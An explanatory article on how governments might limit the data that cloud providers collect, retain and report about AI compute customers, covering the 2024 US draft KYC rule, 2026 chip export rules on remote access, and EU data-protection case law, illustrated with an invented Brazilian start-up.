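# Data minimization and retention limits in cloud compute reporting to governments

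## What is cloud compute reporting, and what does limiting its data mean?

Under cloud compute reporting, companies that rent out computing power record who their customers are and what large jobs they run, and keep this information for a government or send it to one. Limiting the data means deciding in advance which facts go into the record, how long they stay there and who may look at them. The United States government set out to require this reporting with an executive order in January 2021 and published a draft rule three years later.

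Compute providers run data centers full of servers and AI chips, and sell time on them over a network. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. The service that matters most here is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published a draft rule for American cloud companies. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, defined IaaS as processing, storage, networking or other basic resources on which customers can run software of their own choice. The customer picks the operating system and programs, and the provider maintains the machines, so the provider can see much more about how a job uses the machines than about what the job does.

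*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers know about their customers, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on conversations with the companies. Providers commonly hold names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and login times, along with the type of hardware each customer rented and for how many hours. They also log power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running properly. Facts about a job, such as chip count, duration and power use, are workload metadata. The customer's code, training data, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and outputs are customer content, which providers normally cannot inspect.

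A provider may have a customer's name without having verified it, and customers can falsify much of what they enter in a sign-up form. When Egan and Heim (2023) wrote *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, American providers had no duty to verify identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed creating one by requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking.

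### Why governments want some of it

The first worry was hacking. Attackers abroad rent American servers, use them to steal data or target critical infrastructure, then drop the account and rent another. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this pattern as its reason for wanting providers to verify foreign customers. It added that foreign resellers of server capacity might not track their customers' identities at all, in which case even an investigator with a court order could not get a name from their records.

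U.S. export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Egan and Heim pointed out that a Chinese company could still use the chips through the cloud without owning them. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to narrow that gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

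Reporting can also cover what customers build. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, often rented ones, so providers are well placed to notice. The 2024 draft would have made them report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim also wanted to use the same information to give early warning of sudden jumps in AI capability and to support domestic safety rules, among other purposes.

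These purposes require different facts about different customers. An attacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so a government that wants to trace attackers needs identity records for a very large number of small accounts (the draft's definition of IaaS covers even free trials). Large training runs involve few customers, and the relevant fact is how much computing they use. Export control depends on who ultimately owns the customer. For most customers, a single form that served all these purposes would collect a lot of information that no one has a reason to want.

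### An invented customer

Suppose a Brazilian start-up rents 1,000 AI chips of the class of Nvidia's H100 from a United States provider for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second on paper, and the start-up's software keeps it at 40 percent of that on average. The total comes out as follows:

- Speed of the whole cluster: 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second
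- Duration: 60 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5.18 × 10^6 seconds
- Total: 4 × 10^17 × 5.18 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

Most of this comes from the invoice. Providers bill by the chip-hour, here 1,000 × 24 × 60 = 1.44 million of them, and anyone who knows the chip model can convert chip-hours into operations. The 40 percent is less certain, because a provider that doesn't measure how busy the chips are can only state a maximum, about 5.2 × 10^24 operations, which Heim and colleagues call the customer's compute budget. This budget doesn't show what the start-up used the chips for, since one large training run, thirty small experiments and two months of answering users' questions could all produce the same bill.

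At the end of the 60 days the provider's file on the start-up looks roughly like this.

| Kind of fact | What the provider has | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, address, names and contact details of the staff who run the account | As good as its checks |
| Ownership | Possibly nothing, unless it asked | Weak without a KYC check |
| Payment | Card or bank account, amounts, dates | Good, though someone else may be paying |
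| Access | IP addresses, login times, devices | Good, though a customer can disguise its location |
| Rental | 1,000 chips, 60 days, 1.44 million chip-hours | Very good |
| Machine readings | Power use, network traffic, perhaps how busy each chip was | Good, but open to interpretation |
| Customer content | Stored on its machines, normally closed to inspection | Unknown to the provider |

Ownership requires the least data of any row a provider could fill in, but it is the deciding one for export control. The draft rule defined a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control of a customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. The export rules look to where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and they measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the start-up, that is 1,000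 × 16 = 16,000 per chip, or 16 million for the cluster. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold in the November rule at 12 million. If the provider were expanding a data center outside the United States to serve this customer, and the start-up's parent were headquartered in Shanghai, shipping the chips to that data center would need a license because of that customer. If the parent were Brazilian, this particular control would not apply, even though the chip count, hours and power readings would be identical.

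### Held records, event reports and periodic reports

What becomes of the file depends on the arrangement, and the word "reporting" covers three that work quite differently.

A held record stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. The draft rule would have required providers to keep their identity files on foreign customers in this way. The provider's own staff can see the start-up's details, as can anyone who breaks in. An official sees them only after asking about this customer, and so needs a prior reason to ask. Heim and colleagues think this arrangement is right in many cases, with disclosure following a warrant or an identified breach of sanctions. Its weakness is that nobody will ask about the start-up if nobody in government has heard of it.

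An event report goes to the authority when something defined in advance happens. Under the draft, a provider would have had 15 days to file after learning of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model of the worrying kind. If the start-up's job met the definition, the government would receive the company's name, owners, payment details and IP addresses, along with the estimated number of operations, although nobody suspected the company of anything. A broad definition sends the authority files on ordinary companies, but a customer who knows the limits of a narrow one can split a job among several providers to avoid a report. Sorting jobs automatically does not remove this difficulty. Heim and colleagues report classifiers that told types of AI job apart with 95 percent accuracy under test conditions, but warn that a 5 percent error rate may still be too high when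 a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A provider files a periodic report on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. The effect on customers can be slight or very large, depending on what the report contains. The annual certification in the draft mainly covered the provider: how it verifies customers, how many it has, and which foreign resellers it uses. It required details of individual accounts only where the provider had failed to verify a foreign customer, so a verified start-up would only have been counted in a total. A different periodic report, such as a monthly list of every large customer and its chip-hours, would keep officials updated on what a whole industry was planning.

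Disclosing usage data to a government creates privacy risks even if the cloud provider had already collected it. Once an event report moves the start-up's file to a ministry, more people can read it and there is a second copy to steal. Egan and Heim argue that oversight through the cloud can work without a privacy trade-off because providers already have the usage data, which is right about collecting the data but not about disclosing it.

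### The vocabulary of limits

*Data minimization* means collecting and passing on only what a stated purpose requires. An authority that wants to know whether the start-up crossed a computing threshold needs the operation count and a name, but not the hours when its engineers logged in. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar choice in its draft, leaving out national identification numbers because it concluded that checking them would be burdensome and was not necessary to verify identity.

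*Purpose limitation* restricts the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, or a compatible one. An agency that received the start-up's IP addresses to trace a cyberattack could not pass them to a trade ministry interested in Brazilian AI companies. Minimization alone cannot prevent this, because even a short record can be used for an unrelated purpose.

There are two kinds of time limits on records. A *retention floor* is the minimum time a record must be kept, so that an investigator who arrives late can still use it. If the start-up closes its account on March 1, 2027, a two-year floor requires the provider to keep the identity file until March 1, 2029. A *retention ceiling* is the maximum time anyone may keep the record, which protects the customer. A three-year ceiling would require the provider to delete the same file by March 1, 2030. If a law sets only a floor, the provider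 may keep the file indefinitely.

An *access rule* specifies who may open the record, on what grounds and with whose approval. It might let two named compliance officers at the provider read the start-up's file, but let an official read it only after a court approves the request. Approval from a court or an independent body before anyone sees the data is called prior independent review.

### Personal data and commercial secrets

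Much of the public debate about reporting is about privacy, and privacy law mostly protects people. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals' data and usually places fewer constraints on data about companies. They find this somewhat reassuring because nearly all customers who run very large AI jobs are companies.

Privacy law gives the start-up only limited protection. The personal data in its file are the names, phone numbers and login records of a few engineers, and perhaps the names of its owners. These deserve protection, but a competitor would be more interested in the rental record, which shows 1,000 chips rented for 60 days from a certain date. From that, the competitor could estimate how large a model the start-up is training, when it might be ready and how much money the company has committed. None of this is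 personal data, so a reporting scheme can comply with a privacy statute and still reveal a company's plans, unless it has separate rules on commercial confidentiality.

Aggregating the data hides large customers less well than ordinary ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could learn about trends from anonymous totals, which is sensible for ordinary customers, but they also stress that few customers operate at the largest scale. If a provider reports that it had one Brazilian customer using more than 1,000 chips last quarter, anyone who follows the Brazilian industry can probably guess which one.

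Some facts belong in both categories. A beneficial owner's name, for example, is personal data, and it may also reveal an investor the company has not announced. The same name is useful for export control because it may point to a hidden parent company.

That overlap illustrates the central conflict. If the provider kept only a company name and an email address, and the start-up were a front for someone else, an investigator would have almost nothing to follow. The provider would have compiled and guarded the record for no benefit. Some companies and groups that commented on the American plans doubted that even fuller checks would work, arguing that capable attackers know how to get around identity verification. If the provider instead kept everything in the table for ten years and sent a copy to the government each month, an investigator would have much more to work with. But so would anyone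 who stole the data, and intruders have broken into compute providers before. Officials working on tax, trade or industrial policy would also have a continuing reason to request access.

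## What do United States rules ask cloud providers to record and report?

The most detailed American plan for keeping records on cloud customers, the draft rule of January 2024, appears never to have taken effect. The rules in force in December 2026 are export controls. They govern shipments of advanced chips, mostly to overseas data centers, and affect cloud customers only because a chip license can depend on who will rent the chips. They concern far fewer customers than the draft rule, which would have created files on a very large number of foreign customers.

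### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers and keep records about them. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI added that providers would report foreign customers who trained large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks, and would make sure that their foreign resellers verified identities too. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined these requirements in one proposal on January 29, 2024, as sections 7.300 to 7.310 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

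In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the proposed AI reports, but he left in place Order 13984, which supports the proposed identity checks. As of December 2026, there appears to be no final rule and no formal withdrawal. No provider has to comply with either proposal. The draft is still the fullest federal list of what a government might want to know about cloud customers, and anyone who writes a successor will probably start from it.

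The proposed rule covered any American company or person renting out infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, though the agency thought most of them did not resell cloud services. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as providers, but one that resold its parent's capacity could still have fallen under the reseller provisions.

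### The file a provider would keep

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, and the places from which the customer would use the service. A corporate customer would also state the jurisdiction under whose laws it is organized and name its beneficial owners. The provider would then collect the same details about each foreign owner and verify them.

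Payment details include card numbers, account numbers, transaction identifiers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses, depending on how the customer pays. These can help an investigator link two accounts that use different names. They are also the part of the file a thief could use most directly.

The last item is the IP addresses from which people use or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. If twelve of the Brazilian start-up's engineers log in twice a day for 60 days, the file holds 12 × 2 × 60 = 1,440 entries, which together show roughly where each engineer works and at what hours. The draft covered only entries related to "ongoing verification" of the customer's ownership or control of the account, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not settle how broadly to read that condition. On a narrow reading, the provider would keep only the logins it used to check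 that the account had not changed hands. On a broad reading, it would keep all of them, since any login might reveal such a change.

Providers would also record which documents they relied on for the checks, what other methods they used, and how they resolved any discrepancy. Under the draft, "a copy or description" of a document was enough, so a provider could look at an owner's passport and keep only a note of what it had seen. That option is good for privacy, but a cautious compliance officer would probably keep a copy anyway, because it is better evidence in an audit.

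Providers would have to keep the file for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and the draft set no maximum. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the two-year figure preliminary and briefly explained that law enforcement needs time to reach the records once it suspects an account. Because the period starts when the customer leaves, some entries could be much older than two years. If a customer opened an account in January 2025 and closed it in January 2035, the provider would have to keep the record of the first login until January 2037, when it would be twelve years old.

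The two-year minimum has two smaller problems. If a customer stops using an account in March 2025 and closes it in December 2027, the draft does not make clear which date starts the two years. The retention paragraph also names only American providers, although foreign resellers would have to run identification programs to the same standard. Missing records at foreign resellers were one reason for the rule, so leaving the resellers out looks more like an oversight than a choice.

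### Who could see the file

The draft included only general privacy protections. Each provider would have to use "encryption and/or other methods" to keep the records from outsiders and from employees without a need to know. A provider could still share records where the law allowed it. The limits also did not apply to sharing security practices or "other threat information" with other American providers and industry groups. The draft did not define threat information, so it was unclear whether a suspect's name and card number counted.

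Customers might not have learned of any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a Customer Identification Program (CIP) as covering, among other things, how the provider will "notify its customers about the disclosure of identifying information". But the section listing what a CIP must contain doesn't include this requirement, so a provider could satisfy the list without deciding when to tell a customer that an official had seen its file.

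The draft's stated purpose was to ensure that identity records existed when law enforcement asked for them under existing law. It gave officials no new power to demand individual identity files. Commerce could demand a provider's written CIP within ten calendar days, as well as those of its foreign resellers, but a CIP describes procedures and contains no customer data. Commerce could also ask for an audit of how a provider ran its program. An auditor would normally want to test a sample of real files, and the draft does not specify whether Commerce could see them.

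### Questions for American customers

The draft exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all American. But providers would have had to ask all customers about their identity to know which accounts were exempt, even though the rule was about foreign customers.

The notice is inconsistent about whose information providers must collect. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers would collect the full minimum list from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The proposed regulation requires the full list only for foreign customers and owners. For everyone else, it lets each provider decide what identifying information it needs, as long as the provider uses reasonable diligence with people who claim to be American. Providers cannot easily give foreigners a different online form before knowing who is foreign, so most would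 probably have asked everyone for the full list.

Once a provider had established that a customer was American, the rest of the draft would no longer apply to that account. This would rightly remove the two-year minimum retention period, but it would also remove the need-to-know and encryption requirements. The information the customer had supplied to prove its nationality would then have less protection under the draft than a foreigner's. The agency evidently saw part of the problem, because it asked for comments on whether to require secure deletion for accounts belonging only to Americans, but it did not propose such a requirement.

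### The annual certification

The provider's yearly form on its own practices would also cover its number of employees and its services abroad, and the provider would submit similar forms for its foreign resellers.

For each account whose foreign holder it had failed to verify, the provider would report when it opened the account, how and by when it planned to verify the customer, and when it would close the account if verification failed. It would also report "any other information available" on the nature of the account. This phrase has no obvious limit, so a provider worried about penalties could read it as covering everything in its billing and usage records, even for a customer who had only failed to produce a utility bill.

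Providers would also report on the form what tools they use to detect large training runs. They would need such tools to answer, and the tools would work by examining workload metadata. So although the form contains almost no customer data, it would give providers a reason to watch their customers more closely.

### Reports on training runs

Only the event report, due within 15 calendar days, would have given the government records naming customers who were not under suspicion. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the report's contents as the customer's identity details and the existence of the training run. Section 7.308 of the draft also lists the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the model of accelerator chip, and the customer's security history.

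A provider could take the chip model from its own records and estimate the number of operations from the bill. But it would have to ask the customer about their company's security history, so Egan and Heim's argument that providers already hold the data needed for oversight does not apply to this field. Commerce could also request more information about a reported run, with no list of what it could ask for.

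Commerce had yet to publish the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, which it was to revise as technology changed. Until then, Order 14110 set a temporary threshold of more than 10^26 operations, with further conditions about the cluster. The start-up's 2 × 10^24 operations are a fiftieth of that threshold, so it would have stayed out of the reports under it. Commerce could later have issued a notice lowering the threshold and brought in many more customers without changing the fields in the report.

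Providers could not have avoided filing by choosing not to learn what their customers were doing. The draft's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it treats willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. This makes sense for enforcement, since otherwise providers could reduce their duties by not checking on customers. But a provider unsure what a foreign customer was doing with several thousand chips would have had to choose between investigating the customer and reporting it to be safe.

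The retention rule for identity files applies only to providers. The draft's provisions on recordkeeping, certification and compliance assessment set no deadline for Commerce to delete the information it received. Commerce could use the certifications and any other information it obtained to decide which providers to examine. The draft's strongest sanction, which let Commerce bar or restrict accounts for a foreign person or country linked to cyberattacks, would lapse after 365 days unless the department published an extension. The draft could easily have set a similar time limit for the reports.

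### Credit for privacy-preserving methods

A provider could avoid most of the identification duties by running an approved program against abuse of its services. The provider would define warning signs, watch for them and respond, for example by monitoring or suspending an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security would look favorably on a provider that joined a consortium to develop what the draft calls "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". These are methods for finding patterns of abuse across companies without linking the data to individuals or devices more than the system needs to operate. The methods should also allow data to be altered, deleted and selectively disclosed.

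This part of the draft is the most relevant to data minimization because it would have let a provider replace a large store of identity documents with a system for detecting attacks. It is less certain that customers would have had more privacy. The draft would also have counted voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in a provider's favor, including supplying forensic information for investigations. The cooperation had to be lawful, but a company that wanted an exemption would still have had a commercial reason to hand over data that nobody had compelled it to produce.

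The exemption did not cover training-run reports. Under the draft, an exempt provider would not have had to collect its customers' names, owners and payment details at sign-up, but it would have had 15 days to report them if a customer began a large training run. In practice, it would still have needed a process for identifying large customers. Thorough checks for the few customers who rent thousands of chips and lighter treatment for everyone else might have been a reasonable compromise, but the draft did not present the arrangement that way.

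### What commenters objected to

Comments from 2021 shaped the draft, and the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized them without attributing individual comments. Most commenters expected the rules to be burdensome. They pointed out that providers don't all collect the same data before opening an account, though they normally collect an email address and a payment method. Some asked for rules that varied with risk, or that covered only the services attackers use most. Others warned that the power to block accounts would send foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

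On cost, the agency replied that many providers already collect the information and that each could design a program to fit its own business. It estimated the total annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower, so the range is of little use to a provider. The estimate of working time is also hard to accept for large companies. In the notice, the agency allows 20 minutes to identify, verify and record a customer, and an average of 274 hours per firm to learn the rule and to develop and implement a program. Even if a firm spent all 274 hours on checks, it could check only 822 customers. This may be realistic for a small reseller, but not for a provider with customers worldwide.

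The agency refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use even small providers to reach the wider network. This is a fair point, since attackers could seek out exempt providers and open accounts there. But without an exemption, small firms with few security staff would have to hold card numbers and ownership records that they might otherwise never have collected.

The privacy comments in the summary are mainly about compatibility with other laws, particularly the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The agency answered that it had sought consistency with them, "either because the specific information requested is not protected", or because an exemption applied. The first reason cannot be true of every field, because the names and login times of individual people are personal data under the GDPR. The second depends on an exemption that the agency did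 not name. Many other commenters supported recordkeeping across a broad range of services, and many wanted American investigators to regain access to domain-name records that had become harder to obtain since the GDPR took effect. The summary does not report any comments on how long the government should keep the data it receives.

### The January 2026 chip rule

Export controls also reach cloud customers, because the government can require information about future users as a condition of licensing a company to ship advanced chips to certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, applies this to chips bound for China and Macau. The agency used to presume that it would deny these applications, but it now considers them case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit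 on memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets a list of conditions.

Several of the conditions concern cloud use. The applicant must describe the KYC procedures that the company receiving the chips will use to keep out prohibited users, such as military ones. The applicant must also list every intended remote user of rented capacity that is located, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

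The description of procedures reveals nothing about any customer, but the list names customers, and the rule sets no minimum size for including them. Most of a Chinese cloud company's customers are likely to be in China, so its list could come close to a full register of who will use the chips. The rule does not specify what the list should contain beyond the users themselves, so an applicant could comply by giving only names and locations. The published conditions also do not require an updated list when customers change, which limits the intrusion but makes the list less useful after a few months.

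The government receives the list from the applicant, which is the exporter and often the chip's seller. The exporter has to obtain the names from the company receiving the chips or from someone else involved in the sale, so a chip seller may learn who its customer's customers are. This information is commercially valuable, and the published conditions don't limit what the seller may do with it. Having the cloud company send the list directly to the government would avoid this problem.

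The applicant must also verify that neither the cloud company nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without authorization. A cloud company can write this into its contracts, but to check compliance it would need some view of what its customers store and where they send it, which providers normally do not have. The Bureau of Industry and Security reserved the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate" but did not explain how it would confirm this one.

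The agency expected about 100 additional license applications a year, a small scale compared with the cloud draft. Ordinary export recordkeeping rules apply to the paperwork, including a requirement to keep it for five years.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule of November 19, 2026 narrows the loophole that let Chinese companies use chips they could not import by renting them in third countries. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the loophole came from the government's own guidance. In 2009 the export agency advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it repeated that position in 2014.

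The new rule still does not require a license for cloud services themselves. Its threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the total computing power supplied to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The shipper of the chips needs a license when it knows that a data center will exceed this threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the control also applies after delivery. If a data center in another country buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese-owned company, the data center needs a license for that change. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

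A data center operator therefore has to know its customers' parent companies when it buys chips and for as long as it rents them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" that extends to direct and indirect ownership or control. The identity file from the cloud draft would not be enough, because the draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual, while the export rule depends on where a company is located. A file could correctly name a Singaporean director with substantial control and still omit that the ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

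The same rule adds a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the cloud customers are, because the agency considers the risk of diversion higher there. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this license if the shipper meets certain reporting requirements. If the start-up's American provider wanted to move its 1,000 chips to São Paulo, this exemption would matter much more than anything about the start-up. The rule also amends parts 743 and 762 of the export regulations, which cover reporting and recordkeeping. The rule is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027, so its details may change.

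### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The earlier estimate of 16,000 TPP per chip rounded this up slightly, and the more exact figures are:

- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- Chips needed to exceed the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5, so the 760th chip crosses it
- The start-up's cluster: 1,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 million TPP

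More powerful chips reach the threshold sooner. At 21,000 TPP each, the limit in the January rule, 572 would be enough.

TPP measures how fast the chips can work. It doesn't measure how long a customer has them or how busy they are. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in a weekend and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, more than 180 times as many, yet both rentals count the same under the threshold. The threshold is therefore a crude guide to what a customer could train, but a provider can apply it without recording hours, power use or network traffic.

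The following table applies the remote-access control to four hypothetical customers of an overseas data center. In each case, the customer is the only one at the data center with more than a handful of chips.

| Customer | H100 chips | Total TPP | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Does the control apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Brazil | No |
| The same start-up under a different owner | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Shanghai | Yes |
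| A smaller AI company | 700 | 11.1 million | Shanghai | No |
| An online retailer that only recommends products | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Shanghai | No, because of an exemption |

For the first three customers, the operator needs the chip model, the number of chips and the location of the ultimate parent. It can take the model and number from the order but has to investigate the parent's location. It needs no workload metadata beyond the chip count and doesn't need to know what the customers are doing.

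The number of customers an operator has to investigate depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley describes computing power supplied to "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural, which could mean counting them together. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest, because linked data centers count together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese-owned customers rent 80 chips each. Each uses about 1.3 million TPP, which is well below the threshold, but together they use 12.6 million and exceed it. If the government counts them together, an operator has to establish who owns even small customers. Counting by corporate group would be much better for data minimization,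 because ownership checks could concentrate on large customers and on smaller ones that might share a parent. However, it would let many unrelated companies rent a large amount between them.

### An exemption that depends on the workload

The retailer in the last row does not need a license because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption seems sensible and spares a large amount of ordinary business, but it means someone has to know what the chips are for, which the size-and-ownership test had made unnecessary.

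The invoice does not show what the customer ran. The simplest evidence is a signed statement from the customer, which discloses little customer information but is easy to falsify. An operator could compare the statement with patterns in power use and network traffic, but these can mislead, and using them gives the operator a reason to collect and keep readings it might otherwise discard. Inspecting the customer's code would be more reliable, but it would expose customer content.

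Mixed use makes this harder. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s, or 31.6 million TPP, and uses 1,500 of them for recommendations. If the exempt chips do not count, the other 500 come to 7.9 million TPP and the operator needs no license. If the retailer then moves 300 chips from recommendations to training a language model, the total that counts rises to 12.6 million and the operator needs one. The customer's identity, ownership and order have not changed, so the operator would have to track the purpose of individual chips over time to notice, or rely on the retailer to tell it. An exemption that reduces the number of licenses can therefore increase the information that companies collect about their customers.

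### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies to chips because export law was built around goods and technology that cross borders. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese-owned company that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia appears to fall outside the new control because nobody exports a chip. The cloud draft would have covered that customer's identity but is not in force.

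A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would address the legal question by adding remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by December. If enacted, it would allow the Commerce Department to require licenses for using controlled chips over a network, including chips that never leave the United States. The bill does not specify which customer records providers would have to keep or for how long, so Commerce would have to decide that in new rules, and the 2024 draft would be the obvious model.

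## What does European data-protection law demand of a reporting duty?

European law lets a government order companies to keep and hand over customer records, but only under a clear law with a stated purpose, and only as far as that purpose requires. The European Union appears to have no equivalent of the American cloud draft, but it has a long series of court rulings on when a state may make private companies store records about everyone. Most of those rulings struck down or narrowed the law under review.

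### The tests in the GDPR

Article 5(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets the basic limits. Point (b), on purpose limitation, requires data to be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Point (c), on data minimization, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". With an exception for archives, research and statistics, point (e) forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. A regulator could therefore publish yearly totals of rented chips long after deleting the customers' names.

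Point (e) limits how long a provider may keep a file even where a law sets only a minimum retention period, because the provider must delete the file once the purpose no longer justifies keeping it. But it doesn't specify a maximum period, so each provider has to work out its own deletion date, and a cautious provider facing penalties for missing records will choose a late one.

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. A provider that keeps identity files because a statute requires it would rely on the ground for legal obligations. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU or member state law, and that law must fix the purpose, serve a public interest and be proportionate to its aim. The law may also specify the types of data, the people concerned, the recipients and the storage periods. Although the GDPR leaves these details optional, the Court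 of Justice of the EU has since required many of them for intrusive schemes.

Legislatures can override purpose limitation. Article 6(4) allows an incompatible new use if a law permits it and that law is necessary and proportionate to protect one of the aims in Article 23. Those aims include national security, criminal investigation and important economic interests such as taxation. Even if a government promises that its trade ministry will never see IP addresses collected to trace attackers, a later parliament can pass a law giving the ministry access, though a court can review that law.

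Article 23 also lets a law restrict people's rights, for example by delaying when they learn that an official has read their file. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Where relevant, the law must specify the purposes, the categories of data, the storage periods, the safeguards against abuse and whether people will be told about the restriction. The American draft left customer notification unclear, but a European legislature that wanted to keep customers uninformed would have to say so in the law and justify it.

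Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 5 requires member states to set time limits for erasing personal data or for periodically reviewing whether police still need it, along with procedures to enforce those limits. Article 6 requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, a group that would include nearly everyone in a register of cloud customers.

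The Court of Justice applied these rules in January 2024 in the case of a Bulgarian man who wanted the police to remove him from their records after his legal rehabilitation. Bulgarian law let the police keep the fingerprints and DNA of convicted people until those people died. The Court held that this was unlawful without periodic review and a right to erasure once the data were no longer necessary. A government database of reported training runs would need a similar review, and the case for review is stronger there because most of the companies in the database would have done nothing wrong.

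Which law applies depends on the recipient's task. A cybercrime unit investigating an attack would follow the Law Enforcement Directive, while a trade ministry checking chip licenses would normally follow the GDPR. Intelligence agencies' own national security work falls outside both, but EU law still limits what a state can make companies store or send for that purpose.

### Who receives protection

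The GDPR protects people, so its preamble excludes a company's name, legal form and contact details. But the regulation fully protects the engineers who log in, the directors who sign the contract and the beneficial owners. It also fully protects sole traders, including their business records, such as the number of chips they rent.

Data protection can extend to a company named after its owner. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a German farm partnership and a farmer objected to a website that published the subsidies they received. The Court held that a legal entity can invoke data protection only if its official name identifies a person, as the partnership's did.

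Other companies have weaker protection from elsewhere in EU law. In 2020, the Court considered a case in which Luxembourg's tax authority, acting on a Spanish request, had ordered a company and a bank to supply information about a taxpayer. Luxembourg law gave them no way to challenge the orders in court. The Court held that recipients of such orders must have one, because EU law also protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate interference. It also required the information to have foreseeable relevance to the tax inquiry, which rules out fishing expeditions. But it didn't require that the taxpayer under investigation be able to challenge the orders directly. By analogy, a compute provider could contest a demand for the start-up's file more easily than the start-up could, though the provider has less reason to do so.

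### How the Court tests a law

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52(1) allows limits on these rights under conditions that the Court applies roughly in this order:

- Legal basis: does a clear and precise law authorize the interference?
- Legitimate aim: does the law pursue an aim that the EU recognizes?
- Suitability: can the measure help to achieve it?
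- Strict necessity: would a less intrusive measure work as well?
- Proportionality: is the aim important enough to justify the intrusion?
- Safeguards: do binding rules prevent abuse?

In practice the Court often runs the last three together.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared invalid a 2006 directive that required telecom companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep the records for between six months and two years. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but it found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to crime. It set no objective limits on official access to the data and did not require independent review before access. It also did not tie the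 storage period to the usefulness of each type of data, or guarantee that the data would be destroyed when that period ended.

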